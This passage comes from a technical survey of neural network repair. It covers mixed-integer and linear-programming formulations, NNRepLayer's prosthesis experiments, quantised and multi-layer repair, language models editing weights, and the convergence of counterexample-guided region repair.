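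A tighter "disjunctive" formulation uses separate copies of the unknowns for the on and off cases, but *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) warns that it can become prohibitively large. Big-M remains popular because it is simple, according to *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026).

### Counting the on/off variables

Each listed input needs one on/off variable for every ReLU neuron from the repaired layer onwards. For a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons and 150 listed inputs, repairing the last hidden layer takes 4,800 variables, the second 9,600 and the first 14,400. Fewer are needed if the bounds already fix some neurons as on or off.

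Longer lists make the program harder to solve because the number of on/off variables is proportional to the list's length, so the number of possible combinations of their values grows exponentially with it.

### NNRepLayer

NNRepLayer is a repair method built on this encoding. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, published the first version, and the 2023 paper applied it to a robotic leg prosthesis. It repairs one chosen layer by solving

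minimise Σₙ ‖yₙ − tₙ‖² + δ

subject to the specification at every listed input it applies to, and no weight or bias in the layer moving by more than δ.

Here yₙ is the repaired network's output at sample n, and tₙ is the target output from the training data. The samples include both inputs where the network broke the specification and ones where it did not. Majd and colleagues add the squared error because they don't trust a small weight change alone to preserve the network's behaviour.

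The result is therefore not always the smallest repair, because a larger weight change is preferable if it lowers the error by more. Without the error term, the program would find the smallest L-infinity repair for the layer. The balance also depends on the number of samples, because each one adds to the error while δ counts only once.

The specification is a hard constraint, so the repair must satisfy it even if violating it would reduce the error. At some inputs, the old target violates the specification. Minimizing the error still moves the output towards that target, but only as far as the specification allows.

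On/off variables can also express "or", which a linear program can't. "The ankle angle is at most 1 or at least 3" needs one extra on/off variable per sample to choose between the two conditions. For five inputs and ten labels, "any label but the current one" needs 45 on/off variables in a single program, instead of 59,049 linear programs. The solver may still have to search through many combinations.

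The squared error makes this a mixed-integer quadratic program. For the output layer, it becomes an ordinary quadratic program because no ReLU follows that layer. The outputs are linear in the unknown weights, the error is a convex quadratic function of them, and no on/off variables remain unless the specification contains an "or". A convex quadratic program without on/off variables can be solved in polynomial time.

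The 2021 experiments used small networks. In one, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each had learned to rotate points by 45 degrees, and the repair had to keep its outputs inside a given quadrilateral at 200 samples. The largest weight change was 0.391 for the first-layer repair, 0.441 for the second and 0.761 for the output layer. These values come from minimising the combined objective, so smaller repairs may exist for each layer.

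### The prosthesis experiments

For the 2023 study, Majd and colleagues used motion sensors on one leg to record a healthy person walking. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to predict the ankle angle from the movement of the upper and lower leg, so that it could control a powered ankle. They used 150 samples for each repair and held out 2,000 for testing.

The experiments covered three kinds of constraint. A global constraint capped the ankle angle at 10 degrees. A rate constraint limited the change in angle between consecutive time steps. A conditional constraint excluded ankle angles between 1 and 3 degrees whenever the thigh angle was between −2 and −0.5 degrees, as a doctor might to protect a patient's joints.

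For comparison, they retrained the network from scratch and, separately, fine-tuned it, in each case until it satisfied the constraint at all the violating samples in the repair set. For both methods, they had to write new target outputs for those samples by hand. The table gives the share of violations each method corrected, followed by the share of test samples that were safe before the repair and unsafe after it. All figures are averages over 50 runs.

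| Constraint | NNRepLayer | Retraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 99% / 0.09% | 98% / 0.65% | 97% / 0.95% |
| Rate | 98% / 0.19% | 98% / 0.28% | 88% / 2.47% |
| Conditional | 93% / 0.11% | 76% / 0.12% | 72% / 0.27% |

After NNRepLayer's repair, 1%, 2% and 7% of the samples that had violated a constraint still violated it. Retraining did about as well on the global and rate constraints, but NNRepLayer did clearly better on the conditional one. NNRepLayer took longer than retraining in all three cases, averaging 233, 112 and 480 seconds against 127, 101 and 180. Both methods kept the repaired outputs about equally close to the original ones.

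No change to the output layer satisfied the rate or conditional constraints, so these repairs had to change a hidden layer. Majd and colleagues also tested repaired controllers on the physical device. The same person walked for ten minutes with the prosthetic ankle attached by an adapter, and the controllers stayed within a rate limit and an angle range of −14 to 24 degrees.

### Repairing only ten neurons

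In a network with 64 neurons per hidden layer, solving the full program for one layer took six hours. When Majd and colleagues allowed only ten of the layer's neurons to change and stopped the solver after 30 minutes, the best objective value was 42.99, about 7% worse than the 40.29 from the full repair.

The restricted program is much smaller. At each listed input, the other 54 neurons in the layer keep their old weights and receive the same values as before, so their outputs are constants and they need no on/off variables.

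The 30 minutes don't include the time spent choosing the neurons. Majd and colleagues found the ten by first solving the full repair problem with an L1 penalty, which favours solutions that change few weights. They also tried picking neurons at random, but for some of those choices the repair problem had no solution. The experiment shows that changing a few neurons can be enough, but it doesn't provide a way to find them with little computation.

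### What the optimality gap certifies

While it runs, a solver keeps the best repair found so far and a lower bound on the size of any repair. The difference between the best repair's size and the lower bound is the optimality gap. Suppose that in the running example, with R = 1, the solver has found the repair of size 0.75 and solved only the first relaxation. The smallest repair then has a size between 0.13 and 0.75. After branching, the best repair's size and the lower bound are both 0.72, so the gap is zero. Solvers usually stop once the gap falls below a set tolerance, which serves the same purpose as the tolerance in the binary search with a verifier.

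If the solver stops early, its best solution is still a valid repair. Majd and colleagues repaired a network with 256 neurons per hidden layer using 1,000 samples, so the program for any hidden layer starts with at least 256,000 on/off variables. They stopped the solver after ten hours and used the best solution it had found, which corrected all the violations they counted. They don't report the gap, so we can't tell how far this repair was from the optimum.

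The gap applies to the program as written, with its one layer, its listed inputs and its limit R. In NNRepLayer, it also applies to the sum of the error and the weight change, rather than to the weight change alone. At an objective value of 40.29, a 1% gap is 0.4, as large as the entire weight change in some of the 2021 experiments. Even a small gap can therefore give very little information about the size of the weight change.

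Rounding can undermine the certificate too, and Majd and colleagues' optimality guarantee assumes no numerical errors. By default, Gurobi treats a value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole. If u is 10,000, a neuron that counts as off can then have a value of 0.1 in the program, which is enough to use up a margin of 0.1. This is another reason to keep the bounds tight and to run the repaired network on every listed input.

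### Inputs outside the sample

NNRepLayer guarantees the specification only at the samples in the program, so violations can remain elsewhere, as 7% of the conditional violations did. The workshop paper *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (Majd, Clark and colleagues, 2023) added a verifier that looks for violations near the repaired samples and returns them for another round of repair. After one round, the network was safe everywhere within a distance of 0.5 of every sample tested. For a distance of 1, this held for 88% of the samples after two rounds and for all of them after three.

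The specification must also be a condition on the network's output. *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models* (2024) addresses requirements such as avoiding a collision, which depend on how the robot moves after the network has acted. It adds a second model that predicts the consequences of the network's output.

### On/off variables for verdicts instead of neurons

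*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* uses a mixed-integer program differently. Its specification requires a yes-or-no classifier to give the same verdict to people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and perhaps slightly in other attributes. For each listed person, the program has one on/off variable, which selects whether everyone similar to that person gets a yes or a no. This step changes only the final layer. The program replaces the earlier layers with bounds on the values entering the final layer, so it needs no variables for the ReLU neurons.

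The drawback is that loose bounds now make the repair larger, whereas in NNRepLayer they only make the solver slower. In the paper's example, the output is y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, and "yes" requires y ≥ 0. Interval arithmetic shows that h₁ and h₂ can each reach 14, which gives a lower bound of −1.8 on y. But they can't both reach 14 at the same input. Their sum is at most 16, so the true minimum of y is −0.6. Guarding against −1.8 takes a total weight change of 0.129, while 0.075 would be enough. The full method uses bounds that account for how h₁ and h₂ depend on the input, which reduces the change to 0.098.

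The objective also doesn't count the changes the method makes to the earlier layers by gradient descent before solving the program. On four standard datasets, the method reduced unfairness by 95.93% on average, compared with 71.44% for the best earlier method.

### Quantised networks

Many deployed networks are quantised, meaning that each weight is a fixed step times a small whole number, often stored in 8 bits. A repair must then change each weight by a whole number of steps. A mixed-integer program can enforce this by writing each change as the step times an unknown whole number. The values entering the layer are still constants, so the sums remain linear.

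Wurm observes that repair tools instead search over continuous weights and then round the result. In the running example, this fails when the step is 0.5. The smallest continuous repair raises both weights into h₁ by 0.72, which rounds to 0.5. The sum inside h₁ is then −1.5, so h₁ is off and the first output can't win. The smallest repair in whole steps has size 1. One repair of this size raises the two weights into h₁ by 0.5 and 1, and lowers the weight from x₂ into h₂ by 0.5.

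Quantised networks often round the neurons' values as well as the weights, and an exact program has to model this rounding at each listed input. The techniques exist in work on related problems. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* encodes such networks as integer linear programs to obtain a complete verifier. *Optimal training of integer-valued neural networks with mixed integer programming* (2020) trains small networks by treating their whole-number weights as the unknowns.

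Work on repairing quantised networks has mostly aimed at recovering lost accuracy. Song, Sun and colleagues (2023) describe *QNNRepair* as the first such method. It compares a quantised network with its full-precision original to find neurons that are on in one and off in the other, especially on images that the two networks label differently. For each neuron it flags, it seeks the smallest L-infinity change to the incoming weights that makes the neuron's state match the original's.

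Song and colleagues call this a mixed-integer program, but their constraints contain no integer variables, so as written it is a linear program. Its solution may not fit the 8-bit format. Matching a neuron's state also doesn't guarantee the right label.

The best result was on MobileNetV2, an image classifier whose accuracy had fallen from 71.80% to 65.86% through quantisation. Repairing ten neurons in its output layer raised accuracy to 70.77%, although repairing ten chosen at random raised it to 70.75%. On VGGNet, another image classifier, repairing one output neuron raised accuracy from 78.57% to 79.29%, but repairing five lowered it to 69.04%. Solving the programs for one layer of 512 neurons took nine hours, and about 9% of the neurons had no solution.

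Two recent approaches do not use a mixed-integer program. A system presented at the programming conference SPLASH (2025) guarantees that a quantised network gives the same labels as the original by catching and correcting inconsistent answers while the network runs, which leaves the weights unchanged. In *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* (2026), language models read the weights of a small 4-bit image classifier and wrote new ones without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 adjusted the rounding in 2,200 groups of weights so that the errors within each group largely cancelled. The repaired classifier reached 77.95% accuracy, 3.5 points below the full-precision network, with no guarantee for any particular input.

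## Changing several layers, or as few weights as possible

The exact methods so far change only one layer. Allowing changes to a second layer can't make the smallest repair larger, because the extra weights can stay as they are, but it makes that repair much harder to compute. A repair that changes as few weights as possible is also much harder to compute.

### Products of unknowns

Suppose both layers of the running example may change. At (3, 4) the hidden values are still h₁ = ReLU(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) and h₂ = ReLU(3w₂ + 4w₄ + 2), but the first output is now

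y₁ = (1 + w₅)h₁ + (−1 + w₆)h₂,

where w₅ and w₆ are changes in the output layer. The terms w₅h₁ and w₆h₂ each multiply an unknown weight by an unknown neuron value. Constraints with such products are called bilinear. With only one free layer, one factor of every product was a known number.

On/off variables don't remove these products. Suppose we already know that h₁ is on and h₂ is off. With one free layer, a linear program would remain. With two, the condition that y₁ leads by 0.1 is

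(2 + w₅ − w₇)(3w₁ + 4w₃ − 5) ≥ 0.1,

where w₇ is the change to the weight from h₁ to y₂. If no weight may move by more than δ, the left side is at most (2 + 2δ)(7δ − 5). Setting this equal to 0.1 gives a quadratic equation with the solution δ ≈ 0.7184, slightly less than the 0.7214 that the first layer needs alone. The new minimum is an irrational number. A linear program whose coefficients are fractions always has an optimum in fractions, if it has one at all.

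Some solvers handle bilinear constraints by replacing each product with linear bounds on its value, then splitting the ranges of the factors to tighten those bounds. If a weight change lies between −1 and 1 and a neuron value between 0 and 9, the bounds can differ from the true product by up to 4.5. Halving the range of the weight change halves this error, but no finite number of splits removes it everywhere. A ReLU needs only one split, into on and off, because it is exactly linear in each half.

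### 3M-DNN

Refaeli and Katz avoid the products by choosing the values in the middle of the network before changing any weights. Their tool, 3M-DNN, cuts the network at a hidden layer, called the separation layer, and proposes new values for its neurons. It then repairs the two parts separately, so that the first turns each listed input into the proposed values and the second turns those values into an output that meets the specification.

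Only one layer changes in each part, so the single-layer method of Goldberger and colleagues applies, with Marabou as the verifier. The size of the total change is the sum of the two changes under L1 and the larger of the two under L-infinity. Cutting the network into more parts allows more layers to change, one per part.

Any repair found this way is valid, because the first part outputs exactly the values assumed as inputs to the second part. The size of the repair depends on the proposed values, and there are infinitely many to choose from, so 3M-DNN tries many proposals, keeps the smallest repair it finds and stops at a time limit. It considers only shifts that are multiples of a fixed step, and it applies the same shift at every listed input.

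Refaeli and Katz compare three ways to choose the next proposal. Random search picks any point on this grid. Greedy search starts with no shift. In each round, it computes the weight change required if each neuron moves one step up or down, then makes the move that requires the smallest change. A layer of 20 neurons has 40 candidates per round. Greedy search can get stuck, because the size of the required change is not a convex function of the proposed values. The third method is Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in programs that play Go. It explores random sequences of moves and uses the size of the weight changes they require to decide which first move looks promising, so it can pass through a proposal that requires a large change to reach one that requires a smaller change.

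### What the search can miss

Refaeli and Katz illustrate the tool on a network with one input, three hidden layers of two neurons and two outputs, without biases. Counting the input as layer 1, these are the values when the input is 1:

| Layer | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Output | 11 | −11 |

The first neuron of layer 4 is 1,000 times the first neuron of layer 3, and the second is 0.01 times the second. The first output adds the two values in layer 4, and the second output is minus their sum. The repair must make the second output exceed the first by at least 0.1. Here are three repairs, measured by L1 size:

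| Repair | Changes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | First neuron of layer 4 to first output: 1 to −1.21 | 2.21 |
| 3M-DNN, cut at layer 3 | First neuron of layer 2 to first of layer 3: 0.01 to 0; second neuron of layer 4 to second output: −1 to 1.1 | 2.11 |
| A smaller one | Second neuron of layer 3 to second of layer 4: 0.01 to 0; first neuron of layer 4 to first output: 1 to −1.01 | 2.02 |

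In the last repair, layer 4 has the values 10 and 0, so the outputs are −10.1 and −10. This repair is close to the smallest possible. The values in layer 4 are never negative, and each originally has weight 1 in the first output and −1 in the second. For the second output to exceed the first, at least one value must have a larger weight in the second output than in the first, which takes a total change of more than 2.

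3M-DNN can't find the repair of size 2.02 when the cut is at layer 3, whatever values it proposes. That repair changes two layers after the cut, and the tool changes only one layer in each part. It would find the repair with a cut at layer 4 and the proposal (10, 0). Refaeli and Katz point out that another cut or proposal might give a smaller change.

Even at layer 3, their proposal is not the best. They lower the first neuron's value from 0.01 to 0. Raising it to about 0.0458 instead makes the first neuron of layer 4 about 45.8, and a change of 2.046 in the output layer is then enough, for a total of about 2.08.

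A grid search can miss such proposals. With a step of 0.5, which Refaeli and Katz use in their experiments, neither 0 nor 0.0458 is on the grid. Raising the first neuron by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the size of the repair and reduces the change in the output layer by only about 0.21. Moving the second neuron by one step also adds more than it removes. A greedy search would therefore stay at its starting point and return the one-layer repair of size 2.21.

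### Tests on handwritten digits

Refaeli and Katz experimented on the digit recogniser described earlier and measured changes by L-infinity. They first compared the three searches on 100 problems with one listed input and 100 with two. They cut the network at its fourth hidden layer and allowed 1,000 seconds per problem. The table gives the average repair size, then the repaired network's average accuracy on test images.

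| Search | One input | Two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1520 / 68.65% | 0.1970 / 63.02% |
| Greedy | 0.0133 / 94.30% | 0.0463 / 92.45% |
| Tree search | 0.0139 / 94.30% | 0.0478 / 92.61% |

Greedy search and tree search did about equally well, and each beat the other on some problems.

The second experiment compared greedy two-layer repair with repair of the output layer alone, on 2,000 problems with one input and 2,000 with two. For one input, the average weight change was 0.0305 with two-layer repair and 0.0307 with output-layer repair. For two inputs, it was 0.0459 and 0.0464. Accuracy was also nearly the same, at 93.97% and 93.94% for one input, and 91.78% and 91.63% for two. With no shift at the separation layer, the first part of the network needs no change, so greedy search starts from the output-layer repair. On average, it reduced the weight change by only about 1% or less.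 The true two-layer minimum could be much smaller, since the search covers only a coarse grid at one separation layer.

Some repairs seriously reduced accuracy on other inputs. For greedy search with one input, the lowest accuracy was evidently 58.56% and the highest 95.65%, although the published results list them the other way round. With two inputs, the worst repaired network had an accuracy of 31.24% with either method.

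Refaeli and Katz ran three-layer repair once, on a single input, with a one-hour limit. It returned a change of 0.251, and the repaired network's accuracy was 88.6%. That change is larger than any of the 2,000 output-layer repairs for one input in the second experiment, even though a three-layer repair can leave two of its layers unchanged. Allowing more layers to change cannot make the smallest repair larger, but it gives the search far more proposals to try.

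### Counting changed weights

Within one layer, a mixed-integer program can minimise the L0 size with one extra on/off variable zᵢ per weight:

minimise z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ

subject to −Rzᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ Rzᵢ for every weight, and the specification at every listed input.

Weight i can change by up to R if zᵢ is 1, and can't change if zᵢ is 0. The ReLU neurons still have their own on/off variables, as in NNRepLayer.

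The limit R affects the answer more for L0 than it did for L-infinity. If R is 2, changing one weight in the first layer of the running example is enough. Raising the weight from x₂ into h₁ by 1.7625 gives hidden values of 2.05 and 2, and the first output leads by 0.1. If R is 1, no single weight can turn h₁ on. Changing both weights into h₁ raises it to 2 at most, which only ties with h₂, so the smallest repair changes three weights. Any known repair gave a safe value of R for L-infinity, but it doesn't for L0, because a repair that changes fewer weights may have to change them by more.

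A large R also weakens the solver's lower bounds. If zᵢ can be a fraction, its smallest allowed value is |δᵢ|/R, so the relaxation minimises the L1 size of the change divided by R. When R is large enough, this bound only shows that at least one weight has to change.

Minimising the L1 size is a common substitute for minimising the number of changed weights, because it tends to leave many weights unchanged. For the output layer, if some repair satisfies the m linear conditions, then at least one L1-smallest repair changes at most m weights. But an L1-smallest repair may change more weights than necessary. Suppose the values entering a neuron are (1, 10, 0) at one listed input and (1, 0, 10) at another, and its sum has to rise by 1 at both. Raising the first weight by 1 does this with one change and an L1 size of 1. Raising the other two weights by 0.1 each takes two changes but has an L1 size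 of only 0.2.

### Searching over sets of free weights

One can pick a small set of weights, hold the others constant, and use a solver to check whether any values of the free weights repair the network. This avoids giving every weight an on/off variable. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Stricman, 2022) takes this approach with the solver z3, for specifications that cover a small region around a point.

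The free weights may lie in different layers, because z3 can handle products of unknowns. However, its underlying algorithm, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, takes time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. Cohen and Stricman limited each call to 600 seconds and used two sizes of network, both with two inputs and two outputs. The smaller has one hidden layer of four neurons and 22 parameters, and the larger has two hidden layers of ten neurons each and 162 parameters.

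For one specification on the smaller network, nine of the 22 parameters could each repair the network alone, and z3 proved that the other 13 could not. Of the 231 pairs, 156 worked, 61 did not, and z3 timed out on the other 14. Checking the single parameters took 110 seconds in total, and checking the pairs took 9,127 seconds.

The L0 minimum here is therefore one changed parameter, but Cohen and Stricman also tried changing pairs because they wanted the most accurate repair. They required the repaired network to label some minimum number of training samples correctly, and varied that number. The best single-parameter repair had an accuracy of 86.95%, averaged over training, test and other sampled points. The best pair reached 99.26%, close to the original network's 99.51%. They didn't limit how much a parameter could change, so these repairs are not the smallest under L1, L2 or L-infinity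 either.

A network with n parameters has 2ⁿ sets of parameters to try, about four million for the smaller network, so Cohen and Stricman propose a greedy search. It tries single parameters first, then pairs, then triples, and skips every larger set that contains one z3 has shown to fail. They acknowledge that this can miss sets that work. In the running example, with a margin of 0.1, changing only the weight from x₂ into h₂ can't repair the network, because at best it switches h₂ off, which leaves a tie. But lowering that weight by 0.5 and raising the weight from x₂ into h₁ by 1.2625 does repair it, and the greedy search would never try this pair. When a set can't repair the network, the search can safely rule out only its subsets.

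The larger network has 13,041 pairs of parameters. To satisfy two specifications at once, Cohen and Stricman took the five best single-parameter repairs for each and tried only the 45 pairs these ten parameters form. In the first round, which required only one training sample to keep its label, 33 of the 45 pairs worked. The best repair over all rounds had an accuracy of 99.56%. For comparison, they alternated between verifying the network and retraining it on samples from the region. This reached 96.07% and took at most a few tens of seconds, while the searches could take tens of thousands of seconds.

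### Language models that edit weights

In November 2026, several groups tested language models as repair tools. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the weights of trained networks and write new values, without gradient descent. One network, with 171,664 weights, steered a simulated car that never got over an obstacle. GPT-6 Astra had the failing network's score and a recording of one episode. It changed about 6,000 of the weights (3.5%), and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

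Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, ran a smaller experiment with faults of known size. He took networks of 1,218 weights that play a repeated game optimally and changed each network's action in one situation. Undoing the damage requires changing two weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a mid-sized open model that was given the weights but could not run the network, repaired the network in four of 18 attempts and located the fault in five. Its median patch changed only one weight. An evolutionary search with 10,000 exact evaluations repaired one network in six and changed every weight.

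All four successful patches changed a single entry. This was possible because several policies are optimal, and an edit could reach a different one without reversing the damage. Reversing the damage was therefore not the smallest repair under L0. The four patches have the smallest possible L0 size only because every repair must change at least one entry. The model's output did not include this argument, and there is no bound on how much the entry changed.

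When the damage leaves a clear numerical trace, language models can often undo it exactly. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) multiplied some weights of two models by unknown factors, and in 13 of 14 sessions the language model restored every rescaled weight to its original value. This depended on how precisely the numbers were stored. On rounded weights, gradient descent recovered more accuracy than a language model given a hint, but changed nearly every weight it was allowed to edit.

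Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, found a similar divide. GPT-6 Astra repaired 84 of 138 damaged networks. It succeeded on all 59 where the weights alone determine the right answer, but on only 25 of the 79 where the test used data that Astra could not see. The family of tasks with the most failures involved photo classifiers that had been trained further on wrongly labelled animal breeds, and Astra repaired 12 of these 43. In all 43 cases, it chose the size of its edit by judgment and never ran the repaired network. Eight language models attempted a few of the hardest breed repairs, and only the newer Astra 6.2 solved any.

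The benchmarks give little reward for a small edit. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) measures an edit's size as the share of weights changed or the relative rank of the change, whichever is smaller. Using the whole allowance lowers the score by only 10%. On 13 repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.404 out of 1. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.571 on the nine it attempted. On language models, no agent's repair came close to one fitted by gradient descent.

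None of these edits has been proved to be the smallest possible, and in one case a smaller edit exists. Takehi and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats the same lines until it runs out of space. The edit changed 0.016% of the weights and raised accuracy on a set of math problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) objects that Astra wrote Python programs to make the edit, which is a different technique from reading raw weights.

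Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, found that the edit changes two layers so that their outputs push the network's internal state away from the direction typical of repetition. GPT-6 Astra spent about eight hours choosing which columns of weights to change and by how much. Barry replaced this search with a linear program that minimises an L1 measure of the edit's size. Its constraints require a strong push during repetition and almost none during useful reasoning.

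Barry keeps the program linear while changing two layers by treating the neuron values from the unedited model as constants. This ignores how editing the earlier layer affects the later one, so he had to test the result on the real model. With the same direction, his edit changed 16,291 weights instead of 130,188. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 51.7%, against 50.9% for GPT-6 Astra's edit in the same test. Barry's edit is not guaranteed to be the smallest either. No solution met every constraint, so he allowed violations at a penalty, then kept the eight most influential columns in each layer and solved the program again for those.

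## Repair that must hold for every input in a region

For a region, the requirement on a repair takes this form:

there is a change δ such that, for every x in the region, A·N(x) ≤ b, where N has the weights θ + δ.

Repairing a region requires a single weight change that works for every input in it, so finding a separate change for each input is not enough. For example, an output-layer change can correct either of the earlier inputs (3, 4) and (2, 1), but not both. Wurm shows that if the new weights must come from a finite grid, region repair is in Sigma-2-P, a class of "exists, for all" problems one level above NP.

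A region contains infinitely many inputs, and each adds a constraint, so the programs in the earlier sections, which handle a finite list of inputs, can't include them all. A solver needs either a finite set of inputs that represents the region or a simpler description of the region.

### The counterexample loop

Goldberger and colleagues use a verifier to choose the inputs. Their loop has four steps:

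1. Start a list with one input at which the original network fails.
2. Find the smallest change to the original weights that satisfies the specification at every listed input.
3. Run a complete verifier on the changed network over the whole region.
4. If the verifier proves the specification, stop. If it returns a counterexample, add that input to the list and go back to step 2.

Suppose the running example must give label 1, with a margin of 0.1, everywhere in the square 2.5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3.5, 3.5 ≤ x₂ ≤ 4.5. Only the output layer may change, and we measure the change by its L-infinity norm. In this square h₁ is always off, and h₂ = 2x₁ − x₂ ranges from 0.5 to 3.5. If a and b are the changes to the weights from h₂ to y₁ and y₂, then y₁ − y₂ = (a − b − 2)h₂.

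The list starts with (3, 4), where h₂ is 2. The smallest repair for that input has size 1.025, with a = 1.025 and b = −1.025. The lead is then 0.05h₂, which falls to 0.025 at the corner (2.5, 4.5), so the verifier returns that corner. With both inputs listed, the smallest repair has size 1.1. The lead is now 0.2h₂, which is at least 0.1 throughout the square, so the loop stops.

Step 2 starts from the original weights each time because the aim is to minimise the distance from them. If each round changed the previous round's network instead, the total change could be larger than necessary even if every step were as small as possible.

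### Why the final repair is the smallest

Let m(S) be the size of the smallest repair for a list S of inputs from the region, and let m* be the size of the smallest repair for the whole region. Every repair for the region also works for S, so m(S) ≤ m*.

If the loop stops, its last change has size m(S) and makes the network satisfy the specification throughout the region, so m(S) is at least m*. Since m(S) is also at most m*, m(S) = m*.

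The first half of the proof applies in every round, so each m(S) is a lower bound on the size of any region repair, even if the loop never finishes. This bound can't fall as the list grows. In the example, the first round shows that no output-layer repair for the square is smaller than 1.025. If no change to the layer satisfies the list, none satisfies the region. Until the verifier succeeds, the loop provides no repair for the region and therefore no upper bound.

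The proof requires step 2 to return a true minimum. If the solver returns a valid change that isn't the smallest, the loop may still end with a correct network, but the size of the change is no longer a lower bound. If step 2 finds only a local minimum, meaning that no slightly different change is smaller, the final repair is also only a local minimum. Solving step 2 to within a known tolerance still gives bounds on m*. If the binary search shows that every repair for the list has size at least L, and it returns one of size U that passes verification, then m* lies between L and U.

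### The test on an aircraft network

Goldberger and colleagues tried the loop on one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Under certain conditions, this network should advise a weak turn or no turn, and a verifier had already found an input where it did not. They allowed changes only to the output layer's 250 weights and minimised the L1 size of the change.

The first repair changed one weight by about 0.002, the second changed one weight by about 0.003, and the third changed two weights by at most about 0.003 each. Goldberger and colleagues stopped the program after several days, while it was verifying the network with the third repair. They had corrected some errors but had not proved that none remained.

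The L1 size of the third repair is still a lower bound on that of any output-layer repair for this property, if the solver found the true minimum. Goldberger and colleagues suggest that the fault may have been hard to correct because the counterexamples were far apart.

Verification was the bottleneck. Judging by the 2026 competition, a single round would probably be much faster today, but that would not necessarily reduce the number of rounds.

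### Does the loop always stop?

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) treats region repair as robust optimisation, in which constraints must hold for every value of some uncertain quantity. It distinguishes two kinds of complete verifier. An optimal verifier returns the worst counterexample, the input that violates the specification most, while an early-exit verifier returns the first counterexample it finds. Most available verifiers are early-exit.

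| Model | Region | Verifier | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, or a network without activation functions | Bounded, with flat faces | Optimal | Yes |
| One ReLU neuron, or a linear classifier | Box | Optimal | Yes |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Optimal | No |
| Even linear regression | Even a bounded interval | Early-exit | No |
| Neural network | Bounded | Optimal | Open |

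The first result holds because a linear function on a bounded region with flat faces takes its lowest value at a corner, which means the worst counterexample is a corner. Once a corner is on the list, every later repair is correct there, so it can't be a counterexample again. The region has finitely many corners, and the loop must stop once they are all on the list, if not before.

A single ReLU neuron's output is monotonic in each input coordinate, even though the neuron isn't linear. So from any counterexample in a box, one can move each coordinate in turn to an end of its range without raising the output, and reach a corner that is at least as bad. The proof assumes that the verifier returns such a corner when several inputs are equally bad.

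For unbounded regions, Boetius and colleagues construct a network in which both the weights and the counterexamples diverge to infinity, although a repair exists. Their example does not minimize the size of the weight change, but a simpler case shows that the loop can also run forever when it does. In the network y = wx + 1, w starts at −1, only w can change, and y must be at least 0 for every x ≥ 0. The smallest repair raises w to 0. A counterexample at x = 10 raises w only to −0.1, which fails for every x above 10. Whatever counterexample the verifier returns, the next w is still negative and fails at larger x.

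Another small example shows how repair can fail with an early-exit verifier. The model is y = θ − x, with θ starting at 0, and y must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1. An optimal verifier returns x = 1, so the loop sets θ to 1 and stops. An early-exit verifier may instead return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each is a counterexample to the previous repair, but θ never passes 1/2, and the region requires it to be at least 1.

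The case that matters most for neural networks is still open. Boetius and colleagues explain that the worst counterexample can lie anywhere inside the region and can move when the weights change, so the argument about corners fails. The unbounded example doesn't apply either, because counterexamples can't become arbitrarily large in a bounded region.

### When only the output layer changes

The open case is repair that may change every weight. If only the output layer may change, the argument about corners still applies. The hidden layers keep their weights, so they divide the region into the same finite set of pieces in every round, and the outputs are linear on each piece. If the specification consists of linear inequalities, a worst counterexample lies at a corner of one of these pieces. A loop that always adds such a corner must stop, although the number of corners can grow exponentially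 with the number of neurons.

This argument doesn't cover the ACAS Xu test, where the specification "a weak turn or no turn" allows several answers. When a specification contains an "or", the worst input can lie in the interior of a piece.

The pieces also stay fixed during a repair in Sotoudeh and Thakur's decoupled networks, so their method can list all the corners in advance and solve a single linear program, with no loop. Boetius and colleagues note that the method's guarantees are limited to two-dimensional inputs.

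### Two margins that force the loop to stop

Requiring a slightly larger margin in step 2 than the verifier checks makes the loop stop on any bounded region, even with an early-exit verifier, as long as the weight changes are bounded. The current repair then meets the larger margin at every listed input, while any new counterexample violates the smaller one. Because bounded weight changes limit how fast the outputs can change between inputs, each new counterexample must be at least some fixed distance from every listed input. A bounded region can contain only finitely many points that far apart.

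In the example y = θ − x, suppose step 2 requires y ≥ 0.01 while the verifier still checks y ≥ 0. Each counterexample is then more than 0.01 above the previous one, so there can be at most 100. The loop ends with θ between 1 and 1.01.

In general, the final change is at least as large as the smallest region repair for the smaller margin. If step 2 finds true minima, the change is also no larger than the smallest region repair for the larger margin. The guarantee is therefore only approximate. The number of rounds can also be enormous if the network has many inputs, because a high-dimensional region has room for many well-separated points.

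### Worst counterexamples in practice

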